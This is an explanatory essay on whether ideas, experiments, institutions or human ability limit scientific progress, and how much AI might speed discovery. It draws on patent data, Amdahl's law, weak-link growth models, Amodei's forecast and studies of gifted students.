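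The second step, from ideas to growth, also did not weaken. Between 1977 and 1982, firms whose stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster increased their sales per worker 1.2 points faster. Between 2012 and 2017 the figure was 3.7 points. But the growth common to all these firms, after allowing for their patents, size and age, rose until the early 1990s and then fell steadily. By the end of the period it was back near its late-1970s level. From 2007 to 2017, firms' own patents still added to their sales, while other factors reduced those sales.

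### Where the growth might have gone

Asterisk blames a decline in allocative efficiency, which is how far an economy shifts business towards its more productive firms. Suppose a town has two bakeries, and one bakes 10 loaves per hour of work and the other 20. If each does half the work, the town averages 15 loaves an hour. If customers move to the better bakery until it does 80% of the work, the average rises to 18. Productivity has risen by a fifth, though neither bakery has become more productive. If customers don't move, the town misses that gain, and a better oven at the better bakery also raises the average by less.

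A 2017 study by Ryan Decker and colleagues, described in Asterisk, found something like this in American data. The average firm's productivity had grown as fast as before, but less productive firms had gained market share. Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates traced nearly all of the loss of dynamism to firms catching up more slowly with the leader in their industry. Nobody has a firm explanation for that. Dominant companies may be keeping rivals out, regulation may favour existing companies, or investors may have become worse at finding promising companies.

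This story is plausible, but the census study supports it less than Asterisk implies. Fort and colleagues found a decline that patenting firms share, whereas allocative efficiency concerns how business moves between firms and can worsen even if every firm grows as well as before. They didn't test what caused the decline. They suggest that ideas may spread less between companies, and point out that firms with more than 10,000 workers produced 59% of breakthroughs in the 1990s but about 70% by the 2010s. Such firms may be better at keeping their ideas to themselves.

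### Can patents stand in for ideas?

Firms choose whether to patent their ideas. Some keep their best ideas secret, while others patent every small variation to block competitors. If firms became twice as likely to patent any given idea between 1977 and 2016, then a 50% rise in patents per dollar would mean a 25% fall in ideas per dollar. The move from manufacturing to software makes this a serious worry, because American courts made software much easier to patent during those years.

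Fort and colleagues reply that if patents had come to contain fewer good ideas, they should have become worse at predicting growth, and they didn't. This is a good reply but not conclusive, because a firm that uses patents to shut out rivals will also grow, even if the patents contain no good ideas. If big firms have become better at excluding competitors, as the team suspects, the link between patents and growth could strengthen for that reason. Their results are also not entirely consistent. The team ran 18 versions of a test for whether firms were getting fewer patents after allowing for research, and two showed a clear decline, including the most obvious version, which compares ordinary patents with research spending.

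Even if patents are a perfect measure of ideas, both groups could be right. Imagine an industry with 100 patents whose researchers add 10 a year, so its stock grows by 10% a year. Decades later it has 1,000 patents, and the same number of researchers still add 10 a year, so the stock grows by only 1%. Each researcher produces as many patents as before, but research productivity has fallen by 90% if it is measured as Bloom and colleagues measure it, by the growth rate per researcher. Fort's team acknowledge that their results don't mean an extra research dollar makes the stock of ideas grow faster. They also complain that economists can fit the growth law to any history by choosing a different β for each industry and period. For example, β is 0.2 for chips and 2.7 for the economy.

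The best reply on Bloom's side comes from computer chips. Transistor density measures what engineers can make, so weak competition among the firms that buy computers can't explain why it took 18 times as many researchers to keep it growing. The same goes for drugs, because regulators approve a drug before companies can market it. Adoption problems could explain much of the weakness in national productivity figures, and perhaps some of the weakness in crop yields, but not the results for chips and drugs. In 2020 Philipp Boeing and Paul Hünermund applied Bloom's method to firms in Germany and China and found falling research productivity there too, which would be surprising if the problem were specific to American markets.

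The patent figures are stronger evidence against the brain-limit claim than against the claim that problems get harder. If problems had become too hard for human minds, each research dollar should produce fewer inventions in every field, in software as much as in steel. But better computers may have hidden such a decline, as they may have done for productivity in the 1990s.

### What unused ideas would mean for AI

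The share of inventors in the US workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020, according to the Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, but productivity growth stayed weak. The group, an American think tank where Fort's co-author Nathan Goldschlag works, argues that AI, which many people expect to speed up growth by adding researchers, might not cause a boom either, even if it produces many more ideas. It lists several possible causes of slow growth besides a shortage of ideas: knowledge spreads more slowly between firms, the workforce grows more slowly and so produces fewer start-ups, and established companies use political connections to protect themselves. It doesn't blame only regulation, since Goldschlag and Alex Tabarrok found that federal rules alone can't explain the economy's loss of dynamism.

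The warning is sensible, but the evidence behind it doesn't show that markets are a bottleneck in the strict sense. If they were, an extra idea would now do little for the firm that had it. But Fort and colleagues found that an extra patent goes with at least as much growth as it did forty years ago, while the growth that firms get without one has fallen. On those figures, AI that gave firms more good ideas would still make them grow faster, though from a lower starting point.

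The gain to the whole economy could be smaller, however. Suppose a typical idea in 1980 was worth $1 million to its owner and $2 million to other firms that copied or built on it. If a typical idea today is still worth $1 million to its owner but only $500,000 to other firms, a study of individual firms would find that ideas pay as well as ever, although the total value of each one has halved. AI would then have to produce twice as many ideas to do as much good. Nobody has measured this loss directly, and Fort and colleagues say it should be studied next.

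AI could also reduce the problem, because it can spread knowledge as well as create it. A small manufacturer that could never afford the engineers of its industry's leading firm can rent the same AI model as that firm, on the same day and for about the same price. If lagging firms' slow catch-up is holding productivity back, this access could matter more than any new invention. But the leader's most valuable knowledge is often in its own records and processes, which public models were not trained on, and the leader also has more money and data to put the model to use.

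## The case that experiments set the pace

Weak markets can waste an idea, but first someone has to find out whether it works, which usually takes a measurement, a prototype or a trial. Even a very clever biologist has to wait for cells to grow. Several writers think testing limits progress in most of science and technology, and that no amount of intelligence can replace it.

### Thinking alone

In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired magazine, defines "thinkism" as the fallacy that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that nobody could work out how the human body functions by reading every published paper and thinking hard, because the papers don't contain all the answers. Someone has to run more experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years because a cell's metabolism runs at its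 own speed. He says physicists 1,000 times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a particle collider.

The claim about physicists goes too far, because people can make new discoveries from old data. Johannes Kepler used observations that Tycho Brahe had already made to work out that planets move in ellipses. But he needed those observations, and no one could have reached the same result by reasoning alone.

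How much simulation can shorten the wait depends on the subject. Kelly is right that a simulation runs faster than the real thing only because it leaves something out, and that people have to check it against the real thing, which takes as long as the real thing does. Astronomers can calculate in seconds where Jupiter will be in 100 years, because the planet's storms and chemistry make no difference to its orbit. But a drug can fail because of one unexpected reaction in the liver, so it is much harder to know what a simulated patient can leave out.

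Kelly accepts that AI will speed up discovery significantly. He argues against people who expect a superintelligence to solve major problems almost immediately, so even a tenfold speed-up would fit his view.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic expects AI to amount to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". In *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, Mukunda (2026) replies that the United States has already tried gathering geniuses in one place, at Los Alamos, where physicists designed the atomic bomb. According to the historian Alex Wellerstein, Los Alamos accounted for 4% of the Manhattan Project's cost of almost $2 billion. The plants in Tennessee and Washington that produced uranium and plutonium accounted for 80%.

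These figures show that a bomb needed far more than physicists, but they measure cost, not time. Better knowledge could also have lowered the cost, because the project built plants for several methods of separating uranium without knowing which would work best. If physicists had known in advance, the project could have saved a good part of that 80%, although it would still have needed at least one enormous plant.

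Mukunda also argues that intelligence is most useful where feedback is fast and clear, as in coding, mathematics and weather forecasting. He contrasts the Wright brothers with Samuel Langley, who had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful as theirs. Langley relied on small models that didn't scale up, and his aircraft crashed into the Potomac River. The Wrights tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel.

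Mukunda presents this as a case where feedback mattered more than resources, but the Wrights also chose their experiments well. A wind tunnel let them test a wing without building an aircraft and risking someone's life. They needed experiments, but good thinking made them much cheaper.

### What stays scarce when reasoning is cheap

Nathan DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos today, starts from a premise that most sceptics would reject. DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, assumes that AI is better, faster and cheaper than people at nearly every scientific task that someone can do on a computer. He then asks what would still hold science back, and finds four things:

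- selection, or deciding which of the many plausible ideas deserve a test
- physical access to instruments, materials and observations
- validation, or working out which claims the results support
- institutional choice, which means that someone with authority has to set priorities, accept risks and answer for the outcome

His example is a search for a material that can survive an extreme environment. AI agents propose 10,000 candidates and use simulations to cut them to 40. The research programme chooses six to make, but the instrument schedule has room to test only two. If the agents had proposed 10 million candidates, the instrument would still have tested two. Those two might have been better candidates, though, and the search needs only one that works.

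DeBardeleben himself raises the objection that selection and validation are largely reasoning, so AI that makes reasoning easier should make them easier too. He answers that a model can't use a measurement nobody has made, and that authority has to come from an institution. This is a good argument that physical access and institutional choice would remain limits, but a weaker one for selection and validation, because an AI that reasoned better than people would also be better at choosing six candidates out of 40.

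But even selection may eventually need new data. DeBardeleben describes a study by Pal and colleagues of a system that generated hypotheses by linking concepts for up to 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred rounds, its new concepts stopped taking it further from its starting point, although it kept finding new links between them. Other systems may do better, but this is what you would expect if reasoning without new evidence eventually becomes repetitive. Using several models doesn't necessarily help, since models with similar training data can make the same mistake.

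Institutional authority is scarce for a different reason than instruments are. Instruments take years to build, but a laboratory could let an AI approve experiments tomorrow. It would hesitate because people want someone to be responsible if an experiment goes wrong. That caution may be wise, but people choose the delay and could shorten it.

DeBardeleben concludes that national laboratories, which own many of the scarce instruments, will become especially valuable when AI's ideas need physical tests. He has an obvious stake in that conclusion, but he admits that the laboratories lose their advantage in mathematics and algorithm design, where nobody needs their facilities.

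### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl argued that extra processors speed up a program less than people hope, because some of its steps have to run one after another. Amdahl's law applies to any process in which one part gets faster and the rest doesn't. If a fraction *p* of the time goes on one part, and that part becomes *s* times faster, the speed of the whole process rises by a factor of

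$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+\frac{p}{s}}$$

Suppose a research project takes ten years, half of them spent thinking, and AI makes the thinking 100 times faster. The five years of thinking shrink to 18 days, but the other five years remain, so the project runs only about twice as fast. If thinking had taken 99% of the time, the project would finish in about ten weeks, 50 times as fast.

| Share of time spent thinking | Overall speed-up if thinking is 10 times faster | If it is 100 times faster | If it is instant |
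|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If thinking takes half the time in a research project, thinking ten times faster than humans shortens the project by 45%, and thinking instantly shortens it by 50%. A superintelligence would therefore add little beyond the tenfold speedup.

It is hard to know which row describes real research. Much of the time in a project is spent on neither thinking nor experiments. *The (R)evolution of Scientific Workflows in the Agentic AI Era* (2025) points out that work stalls until researchers get round to analysing data, planning the next experiment or coordinating equipment at different sites. AI agents could remove many of these delays, and the paper says discovery could become 100 times faster. By Amdahl's law, removing delays and speeding up thought could achieve that only if delays and thought take up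 at least 99% of the time today. Otherwise experiments would have to get faster too, perhaps by having robots run them.

The law also describes how long one project takes, and a field can have many projects. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which applies the formula to people working with AI agents, mentions the standard counterpoint that extra agents can take on more routine problems in the same time instead of finishing one problem sooner. Similarly, a laboratory that can't shorten a five-year study could run ten at once, if it had the money and equipment, and the field would have ten answers after five years instead of one answer.

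### The economists' weak links

Economists use a similar idea for the whole economy. They measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). Suppose that thinking and experiments are equally important, both start at 1, and AI raises thinking to 100 while experiments stay at 1.

| σ | Output |
|---|---|
| Unlimited, so that either input can fully replace the other | 50.5 |
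| 1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 |
| 0, so that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments | 1 |

Whenever σ is below 1, output has a ceiling that more thinking cannot raise, and economists call the scarce inputs weak links. When σ is 0.5, the formula is the harmonic mean from Benjamin Jones's work, which is also Amdahl's law with half the time spent on thinking. The condition that σ is below 1 is easy to overlook. Ryu, in *Impact of AI on Scientific Knowledge Production*, describes a model that multiplies together the productivities of four stages of research. In that model, making one stage 100 times as productive makes the whole 100 times as productive, however poor the other three are, which contradicts Ryu's claim that the weakest stage limits the whole.

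In a 2017 paper, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones treated AI as perhaps the next phase of the automation that began with steam and electricity. When production has weak links, growth depends increasingly on the essential tasks that machines still do badly. Tasks that machines do well become cheap, so people spend a smaller share of their money on them, and improving them further matters less.

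Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, compare such a model with American economic history. They find that machines' productivity on individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation helps mainly by moving tasks from people to machines, which improve faster, and it accounts for around half of past growth, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026). But perfecting any one task adds little to total output. Software is about 2% of American output, and Charles Jones calculates that an infinite amount of it would therefore make the country only about 2% richer.

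That figure assumes that software keeps doing the jobs it does now. If it could also run companies and design drugs, it would affect much more than 2% of the economy. The same model can therefore produce very different forecasts. Coey (2026) reports in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that, in one of the model's results, AI raises output by only 4% by 2040, with a growth explosion perhaps detectable some time after 2100. In the model's fastest scenario, where AI makes everything improve as fast as computer chips, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor (2026), who expects automation to come sooner, predicts at least 30% by then in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*. Weak links by themselves therefore don't rule out very fast growth, which also depends on how soon machines take over the remaining tasks.

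It also matters whether the weak links are human or physical. In a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Charles Jones observes that a desk computer today has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. One reason, he writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), is that people still decide what to test. AI could take over that decision without ending a shortage of telescopes. We can't tell from the history of computers which limit mattered more, because human judgement and the physical world both stayed slow throughout.

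### More ideas than anyone can use

Organisations also change slowly. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will take decades to transform the economy, because firms and governments have to reorganise around it. Factories, for example, gained little from electricity until owners stopped arranging machines around one central engine, gave each machine its own motor, and redesigned the building and the work in it.

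Kapoor and Narayanan (2025) argue in *Could AI slow science?* that AI could slow scientific progress. The number of papers has risen sharply without a matching rise in progress, which they call the production-progress paradox. Universities reward researchers for publishing a lot, and AI makes publishing easier. It also tempts researchers to use methods they don't understand. Kapoor and Narayanan have identified more than 600 papers affected by errors in the use of machine learning. If writing papers was never the bottleneck, more papers won't help, and they may make the real bottlenecks worse.

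AI is more likely to slow science if the extra papers take up researchers' scarce time, such as when reviewers have to read them to find the good ones or someone spends a year building on a false result. Both already happen, but AI could also help find errors, so the net effect depends on whether checking papers gets easier as fast as writing them does.

Hemanth Asirvatham and Elliott Mokski, who work at OpenAI, expect good ideas to pile up too. According to Wallstreetcn's Chinese translation, *OpenAI员工长文* (2026), their essay *The Eternal Complement* appeared in October 2026 on the company's blog, which gives its authors' own views. Two inputs are complements if having more of one makes the other more valuable. For example, a better telescope makes a good question about the stars more valuable, and vice versa.

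They think frontier ideas need more and more support to be realised. Galileo's telescope was two lenses and a tube, while the James Webb Space Telescope cost $10 billion and involved more than 300 organisations from 14 countries. A modern chip factory costs five times as much as one did 30 years ago. The number of technicians has grown twice as fast as the number of scientists. They call the ability to organise all this "institutional intelligence".

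In their account, AI first makes ideas easier to carry out, since one person can now write software that once took a whole organisation. Later it produces ideas faster than laboratories, factories and power stations can handle them. But they accept that better minds might also design a cheaper particle accelerator or find a cheaper source of energy. The rising cost of instruments reflects how people have made discoveries so far, and a more capable designer might not need to spend as much.

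### Amodei's forecast

Amodei accepts most of these limits in *Machines of Loving Grace*, the 2024 essay with the air force example. He lists the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, laws and human habits, and the laws of physics. Like Kelly, he thinks particle physicists lack data, and he doubts that superintelligence would help them much, except perhaps to build a bigger accelerator sooner. Yet he guesses that powerful AI could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years.

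Amodei defines powerful AI as millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. It could also direct laboratory robots and human assistants. He pictures it as a virtual biologist that decides which experiments to run and invents new ways to measure things, whereas critics often picture a tool that analyses data but can't improve it.

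Amodei's case rests on a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, that he says arguably drive more than half of all progress in biology. Many are new tools, such as better microscopes, cheap genome sequencing and CRISPR gene editing. Kelly makes a similar point in *Without a theory of intelligence*, tracing the germ theory of disease to the microscope. If AI made ten such discoveries a year instead of one, Amodei thinks most other progress in biology and medicine would follow.

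He gives several reasons for thinking that intelligence is what limits these discoveries. The same few researchers often make them repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many came from small projects without much money. Some came much later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. Most discoveries of this kind don't depend on each other, so AI could work on many of them at once.

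CRISPR is a weaker example than it looks. In 2005, biologists worked out what it was for, partly by noticing that it contained pieces of DNA that matched DNA from viruses. They couldn't have spotted those matches in the 1980s, because they had sequenced very few viruses by then. Biologists therefore spent some of the 25 years waiting for data and some doing laboratory work. A cleverer biologist would probably have shortened the rest, but nobody knows by how much.

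Amodei also thinks that limits that look fixed at first can loosen over time. AI might develop tests on cells in a dish that replace slow animal experiments, or help to reform the rules for clinical trials. Even under the existing rules, a treatment that clearly works can get through quickly, as the Covid vaccines did. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that AI could also find patients for trials by searching health records, which now takes people a lot of time. These changes would shrink the part of the process that Amdahl's law treats as fixed.

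Amodei is very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, because some experiments have to follow others and too many things would have to go right first time. Mukunda uses Amodei's list of limits to cast doubt on the forecast, but Amodei had already allowed for them when he guessed that AI would speed up progress about tenfold. Amodei runs a company that sells AI, and he calls his numbers guesses, so the forecast is better evidence of what an informed optimist expects than of what will happen.

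Amdahl's law shows what the forecast requires. To run ten times as fast, the ten-year project with five years of thinking and five of everything else has to finish in one year. Even if thinking takes no time, AI has to cut the other five years to one. It could do that with faster experiments or fewer of them. The field as a whole could also speed up by running ten times as many projects at once, but that would take roughly ten times as many laboratories, which someone would have to build and pay for.

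### How many experiments can reasoning save?

Amodei and the sceptics agree that AI needs experiments, but they disagree about how many good reasoning can replace. A simple example shows how large that number can be.

Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 compounds kills a certain bacterium, and each test takes a month. Testing them one at a time would take about 500 months on average, or more than 40 years. It is much quicker to mix half of them together and test the mixture. If the bacteria die, the right compound is in that half; otherwise it is in the other. Halving the list every month leaves one compound after ten months.

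A better plan takes only one month. A researcher gives each compound a different ten-digit number made of zeros and ones, then prepares ten mixtures. The first mixture contains every compound whose first digit is 1, the second contains every compound whose second digit is 1, and so on. The researcher tests all ten mixtures at the same time. If the bacteria die in only the first and fourth dishes, the right compound is number 1001000000.

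Good planning has cut the time from 40 years to a month without making any test faster. But no plan can guarantee an answer with fewer than ten tests, because nine yes-or-no results can tell apart only 512 compounds. Using fewer requires prior knowledge about the compounds. If existing data rule out all but eight, three tests are enough. Those three tests would still take a month, even with an AI that thought a million times faster, because the bacteria would take just as long.

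Real research is rarely this simple. Compounds in a mixture can interfere with each other, tests sometimes give wrong results, and nobody can give 500 drugs to one patient. Often researchers can't even list the possibilities in advance, and they learn what to ask next only from a surprising result. Then they have to run experiments one after another, and planning saves much less.

Asirvatham and Mokski describe two possible futures that differ in how much AI can work out before it needs new experiments. In a "civilisation of depth", AI draws most of its conclusions from first principles and existing data, then runs a few well-chosen experiments. Dmitri Mendeleev did something like this when he predicted undiscovered elements from the gaps in his periodic table. In a "civilisation of width", nature is too complicated for that, and a superintelligence might plan the next century of experiments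 in an afternoon, then wait a century for the results. They place biology closer to width, which counts against Amodei's forecast of a tenfold speedup in that field.

Neither side has measured how many experiments reasoning could save. Amodei's factor of ten is a guess, and DeBardeleben's search for a material is a thought experiment. Comparing human scientists may provide indirect evidence, since they differ in ability and many work in the same field with similar equipment. If the best scientists make far more discoveries than their colleagues with the same number of experiments, a better mind can save many experiments, and Amodei's forecast is more plausible.

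## Do abler minds make more discoveries?

If human intelligence limits progress, abler people should make more discoveries, and extra ability should help at every level. Researchers who have followed gifted children into adulthood mostly find this pattern, especially in mathematics. They also find that many able people never go into research.

### Olympiad scores and later mathematics

Each year, countries send teams of up to six high-school students to the International Mathematical Olympiad. The students work alone on six problems worth seven points each, so the maximum score is 42. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) traced the later careers of the 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000, using databases of mathematics doctorates, papers and citations.

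After controlling for country and year, they found that each extra point was associated with a 1 percentage point higher chance of a doctorate in mathematics, 2.6% more papers and 4.3% more citations. A student who scored 11 points (one standard deviation) more than another could expect to publish about a third more papers and receive about 60% more citations. Points on the hardest problems predicted later success better than points on the easier ones, which suggests that ability still matters near the top.

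The differences are largest for the most exceptional work. Among people with doctorates in mathematics, Olympiad gold medallists were 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in the subject, as graduates of the ten leading departments. That ratio depends on very few people, since only about nine Olympiad competitors, or about 0.2%, won the medal. The medal also favours early developers, because mathematicians over 40 can't win it.

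Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang (2024), in *Finding Young Einsteins*, used a broader list of 126 scientific awards and found a similar pattern. One in 56 gold medallists from the mathematical Olympiad had won a major prize, compared with about one in 150 silver medallists. Caltech had the highest rate among the leading universities they looked at, one in 862 undergraduate alumni.

Prizes exaggerate how much the winner adds, though. If one mathematician proves a theorem this year and a rival would have proved it next year, the first gets the whole prize for having the proof only a year sooner. So someone who is 50 times as likely to win a medal doesn't necessarily contribute 50 times as much.

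Olympiad problems also differ from research problems because they always have a solution, and students have to find it within hours. The mathematician Goro Shimura, quoted in *Great Mathematicians on Math Competitions and "Genius"*, thought that young people serious about mathematics would "lose nothing by ignoring" the contest. But if the Olympiad is a poor test of mathematical ability, the real link between ability and discovery is probably stronger than it appears in these figures, because errors in measuring ability usually make its effect look smaller.

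The score itself might cause later success, by giving students confidence or getting them into a better university. Agarwal and Gaule admit in an online appendix that they can't test this directly.

### Differences within the top 1%

Some people think that scientists need to be clever but that extra ability makes no difference beyond a certain level. Ordinary school tests can't settle this because the most able children all get nearly full marks. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley began in 1971, avoids this problem by giving 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, a test designed for college applicants four or five years older.

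The study grew to more than 5,000 people. Lubinski and Benbow (2006), in *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years*, point out that the top 1% of people span over a third of the whole range of ability. Among children who scored at least 500 on either half of the SAT, as about one child in 200 does, 30% had earned a doctorate 20 years later. Among those who scored at least 700, about one child in 10,000, 50% had earned one, compared with about 1% of the whole American population.

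Doctorates here include degrees in law and medicine, so they are a poor measure of discovery. Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008), in *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*, looked instead at patents and scientific publications. They tracked 1,586 people in the top 1% for more than 25 years and grouped them by their highest degree. Within each group, people with higher mathematics scores at 13 were more likely to have at least one patent or publication, so the scores predicted more than who would stay at university longest. Lubinski and Benbow (2021) add that the gap between the top and bottom quarters of the top 1% remains after accounting for the quality of the university people attended.

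This is good evidence against a plateau, but the results could still flatten gradually. The 700 group is 50 times rarer than the 500 group, yet its doctorate rate is less than twice as high. But a doctorate rate can't go above 100%, so it would flatten somewhat even if discoveries did not.

Many of the children also received extra teaching through the study, so some of their later success may come from that rather than from ability. At its summer programmes, children who scored 500 could learn a full high-school course in three weeks, and those who scored 700 could learn at least twice as much in that time. The children also entered through talent searches, so they may not be representative, but *Improving Gifted Talent Development Can Help Solve Multiple Consequential Real-World Problems*, a review of this research, reports that the findings within the top 1% also hold in random samples.

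The difference in learning speed matters in itself, because fast learners can carry more of the burden of knowledge.

### More prizes in mathematics than in chemistry

Extra ability may help more in some sciences than in others. Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang matched 2,124 prizewinners from 2010 to 2023 with the records of five Olympiads and found 107 former competitors among them. Mathematics competitors won 82% of the awards that went to this group. Informatics competitors won ten and physics competitors nine, but chemistry competitors won only one and biology competitors none.

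The chemistry Olympiad began in 1968, 21 years before the informatics Olympiad, so its former competitors have had plenty of time to win prizes. Many also trained as researchers. Of the top 100 scorers in the 2000 chemistry Olympiad, 66% earned doctorates, compared with 65% in the mathematics Olympiad that year.

You would expect this if progress depends mostly on reasoning in mathematics and more on the speed of experiments in chemistry. But there are other explanations. Chemists may win their prizes later in life, whereas mathematics has a famous prize for people under 40. The chemistry contest may also be a worse test of the abilities that chemists need. The prize counts are therefore only weak evidence that a better mind would achieve less in a laboratory science than in mathematics.

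### How much ability goes unused

Agarwal and Gaule find that among Olympiad participants with the same score, those from low-income countries publish 34% fewer mathematics papers and receive 56% fewer citations than those from high-income countries. Their other estimates link a gap of that size to a score about 13 points lower, which is a large difference in ability.

Much of the gap comes from people who leave mathematics. Participants from low-income countries are 16 percentage points less likely to earn a doctorate in the subject. Agarwal and Gaule found no sign that the medallists among them were more likely to end up in other academic fields or in visible industry jobs. Participants may leave because poorer countries tend to have weaker universities, or because people with little money need a career that pays sooner. The gap could also arise if students from poorer countries trained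 harder for the contest, so that the same score reflected less ability. Agarwal and Gaule think this less likely, because training camps and materials are presumably better in rich countries.

If participants from low- and middle-income countries did as well as those from rich ones, the whole group would produce about 10% more papers and receive 17% more citations. This estimate leaves out everyone who never reached an Olympiad. High-income countries had about 15% of the world's people but 64% of the gold medallists, roughly ten times as many medallists per head as everywhere else. The limit of six students per country exaggerates this difference, since China can send no more students than Luxembourg, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

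Opportunity is unequal even in Finland, which has low income inequality and free universities. *Parental Education and Invention* (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2023) studied 1.45 million Finns born between 1953 and 1981, of whom 9,844 had patented an invention. Children of the highest-paid parents were about ten times as likely to become inventors as children of the lowest-paid, a similar ratio to that in the United States.

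Most of this reflected the parents' education rather than their income. Educated parents might pass on more ability, so to isolate the effect of education, the economists used the distance between a parent's birthplace and the nearest university when the parent was 19. Living nearby makes a degree more likely but shouldn't affect how talented a person's future children are. They found that having a parent with a master's degree greatly raised a child's chance of becoming an inventor. The effect was much weaker for children who went to school after Finland introduced comprehensive schools in the 1970s, so better schooling can recover some of the lost talent.

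In a 2017 paper, the same economists had compared the effects of ability and family background on invention, using intelligence tests that Finnish men take during military service. As Agarwal and colleagues summarise, being in the top 10% raised a man's chance of inventing something by 2 to 3 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 1%. That was almost five times the effect of having a high-income father, and ability still mattered when the economists compared brothers. But these figures also mean that even in the top 10%, well over nine in ten men never patented anything.

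Finnish men are also eight times as likely as women to become inventors (1.2% against 0.15%). The tests covered only men, so the data can't show how much of this gap is due to ability, but a gap that large probably has more to do with careers. Lubinski and Benbow found that mathematically gifted girls earned advanced degrees about as often as boys but more often went into law, medicine and other fields outside mathematics and engineering. Some of the boys also took up work outside science. Four decades later, 4.1% of the people in two groups from the American study had tenure at a major research university, and 4.7% were top executives or lawyers at major firms, according to *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females* (2015).

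This evidence supports only part of the brain-limit claim. More ability does seem to produce more discovery, so research may well be short of able minds. But if so, part of the shortage comes from schools, poverty and career choices. People can't have reached the limit of what human brains can do while so many of the most able work outside research.

### When more able people arrive

Finding more able people would speed up a field only if the field could take them in. The collapse of the Soviet Union, which led to bigger teams in some areas of mathematics, also gives some evidence on this. Soviet mathematicians had specialised in different subjects from American ones. In the late 1980s they published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 on statistics. More than 1,000 of them emigrated after the collapse, including 336 to the United States.

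*The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) compared 29,392 American mathematicians by how closely their earlier work matched Soviet specialities. After the Soviet collapse, an American working on integral equations had many new rivals and potential colleagues, while a statistician had hardly any.

The newcomers published an average of 27 papers each from 1992 to 2008, compared with about 7 for the Americans. Some Americans benefited, including Persi Diaconis of Harvard, who had been stuck on a problem for 20 years until a Soviet visitor helped him.

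But Americans who worked on Soviet specialities published less on average. Borjas and Doran estimate that an American whose work matched the Soviet pattern completely would have written 2.2 fewer papers over those 17 years than one whose work didn't match it at all. That is about a third of the average American's output, although few people were at either extreme. Among the quarter whose work matched most closely, the number of papers in the most-cited tenth fell by about 20%. Those who wrote papers with the newcomers avoided this loss but didn't gain. Young mathematicians were especially likely to stop publishing. In total, papers by the newcomers roughly replaced the ones that Americans no longer wrote.

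Borjas and Doran attribute this to the limited number of university posts and the limited time mathematicians had to read each other's work. The head of Harvard's mathematics department and the university's president asked 54 foundations for money to help Soviet mathematicians move into American mathematics, and all of them refused.

Excellent new thinkers hardly raised the number of papers in mathematics, but that number is a poor measure of discovery here. If journals print 1,000 papers a year and 100 excellent ones arrive, editors can drop the 100 weakest, and mathematics improves although the total stays the same. A lack of new discoveries would be a serious problem for the brain-limit claim, because mathematics is nearly all thinking. Borjas and Doran show convincingly that the newcomers displaced other people, but they don't show that mathematics gained nothing from them.

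AI would face only some of the same limits. A machine doesn't need a professorship, so a shortage of posts wouldn't hold it back. But mathematicians would still have limited attention to give its results, which is already a problem with long machine-written proofs.

### Beyond the human range

A machine could surpass the ablest person by much more than that person surpasses the average, but ability tests can't measure that gap. IQ scores show how people compare with each other, with the average set at 100. Someone with an IQ of 160 is therefore not twice as clever as someone with an IQ of 80, and an IQ of 1,000 would have no clear meaning. Mathematical Olympiad scores can't measure the gap either, because they stop at 42.

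Even a perfect scale wouldn't solve the problem. The table extends the economists' weak-link example, where only thinking improves, to smaller improvements and shows how much progress each would bring.

| How easily thinking can replace other inputs | Thinking 10% better | Twice as good | 100 times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completely | 1.05 | 1.50 | 50.5 |
| Fairly easily (σ = 1) | 1.05 | 1.41 | 10 |
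| With difficulty (σ = 0.5) | 1.05 | 1.33 | 1.98 |

A 10% improvement in thinking has almost the same effect in all three cases. Even when thinking is twice as good, the results are too close to tell apart reliably using patents and publications. But when it is 100 times as good, the highest result is about 25 times the lowest. Researchers could therefore measure the value of human ability carefully and still not know whether a superintelligence would make progress 50 times as fast or only twice as fast.

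Comparisons between people could also miss abilities that no person has. Our brains are about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and someone who had studied only the differences between clever and dull chimpanzees would not have predicted that humans would build telescopes. This suggests that a large enough difference in minds can matter far more than small differences do. The comparison is imperfect, though, because people had much the same brains for tens of thousands of years before they built telescopes, as Vinding's historical argument emphasises.

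The error could go the other way if abilities that usually occur together in people don't in machines. A teenager who does brilliantly at the Olympiad may also be good at choosing problems, noticing when an approach is failing and sticking with a question for years. Those abilities may explain much of the teenager's later success. A machine could get a perfect score without them, and would then make far fewer discoveries than a person with the same score.

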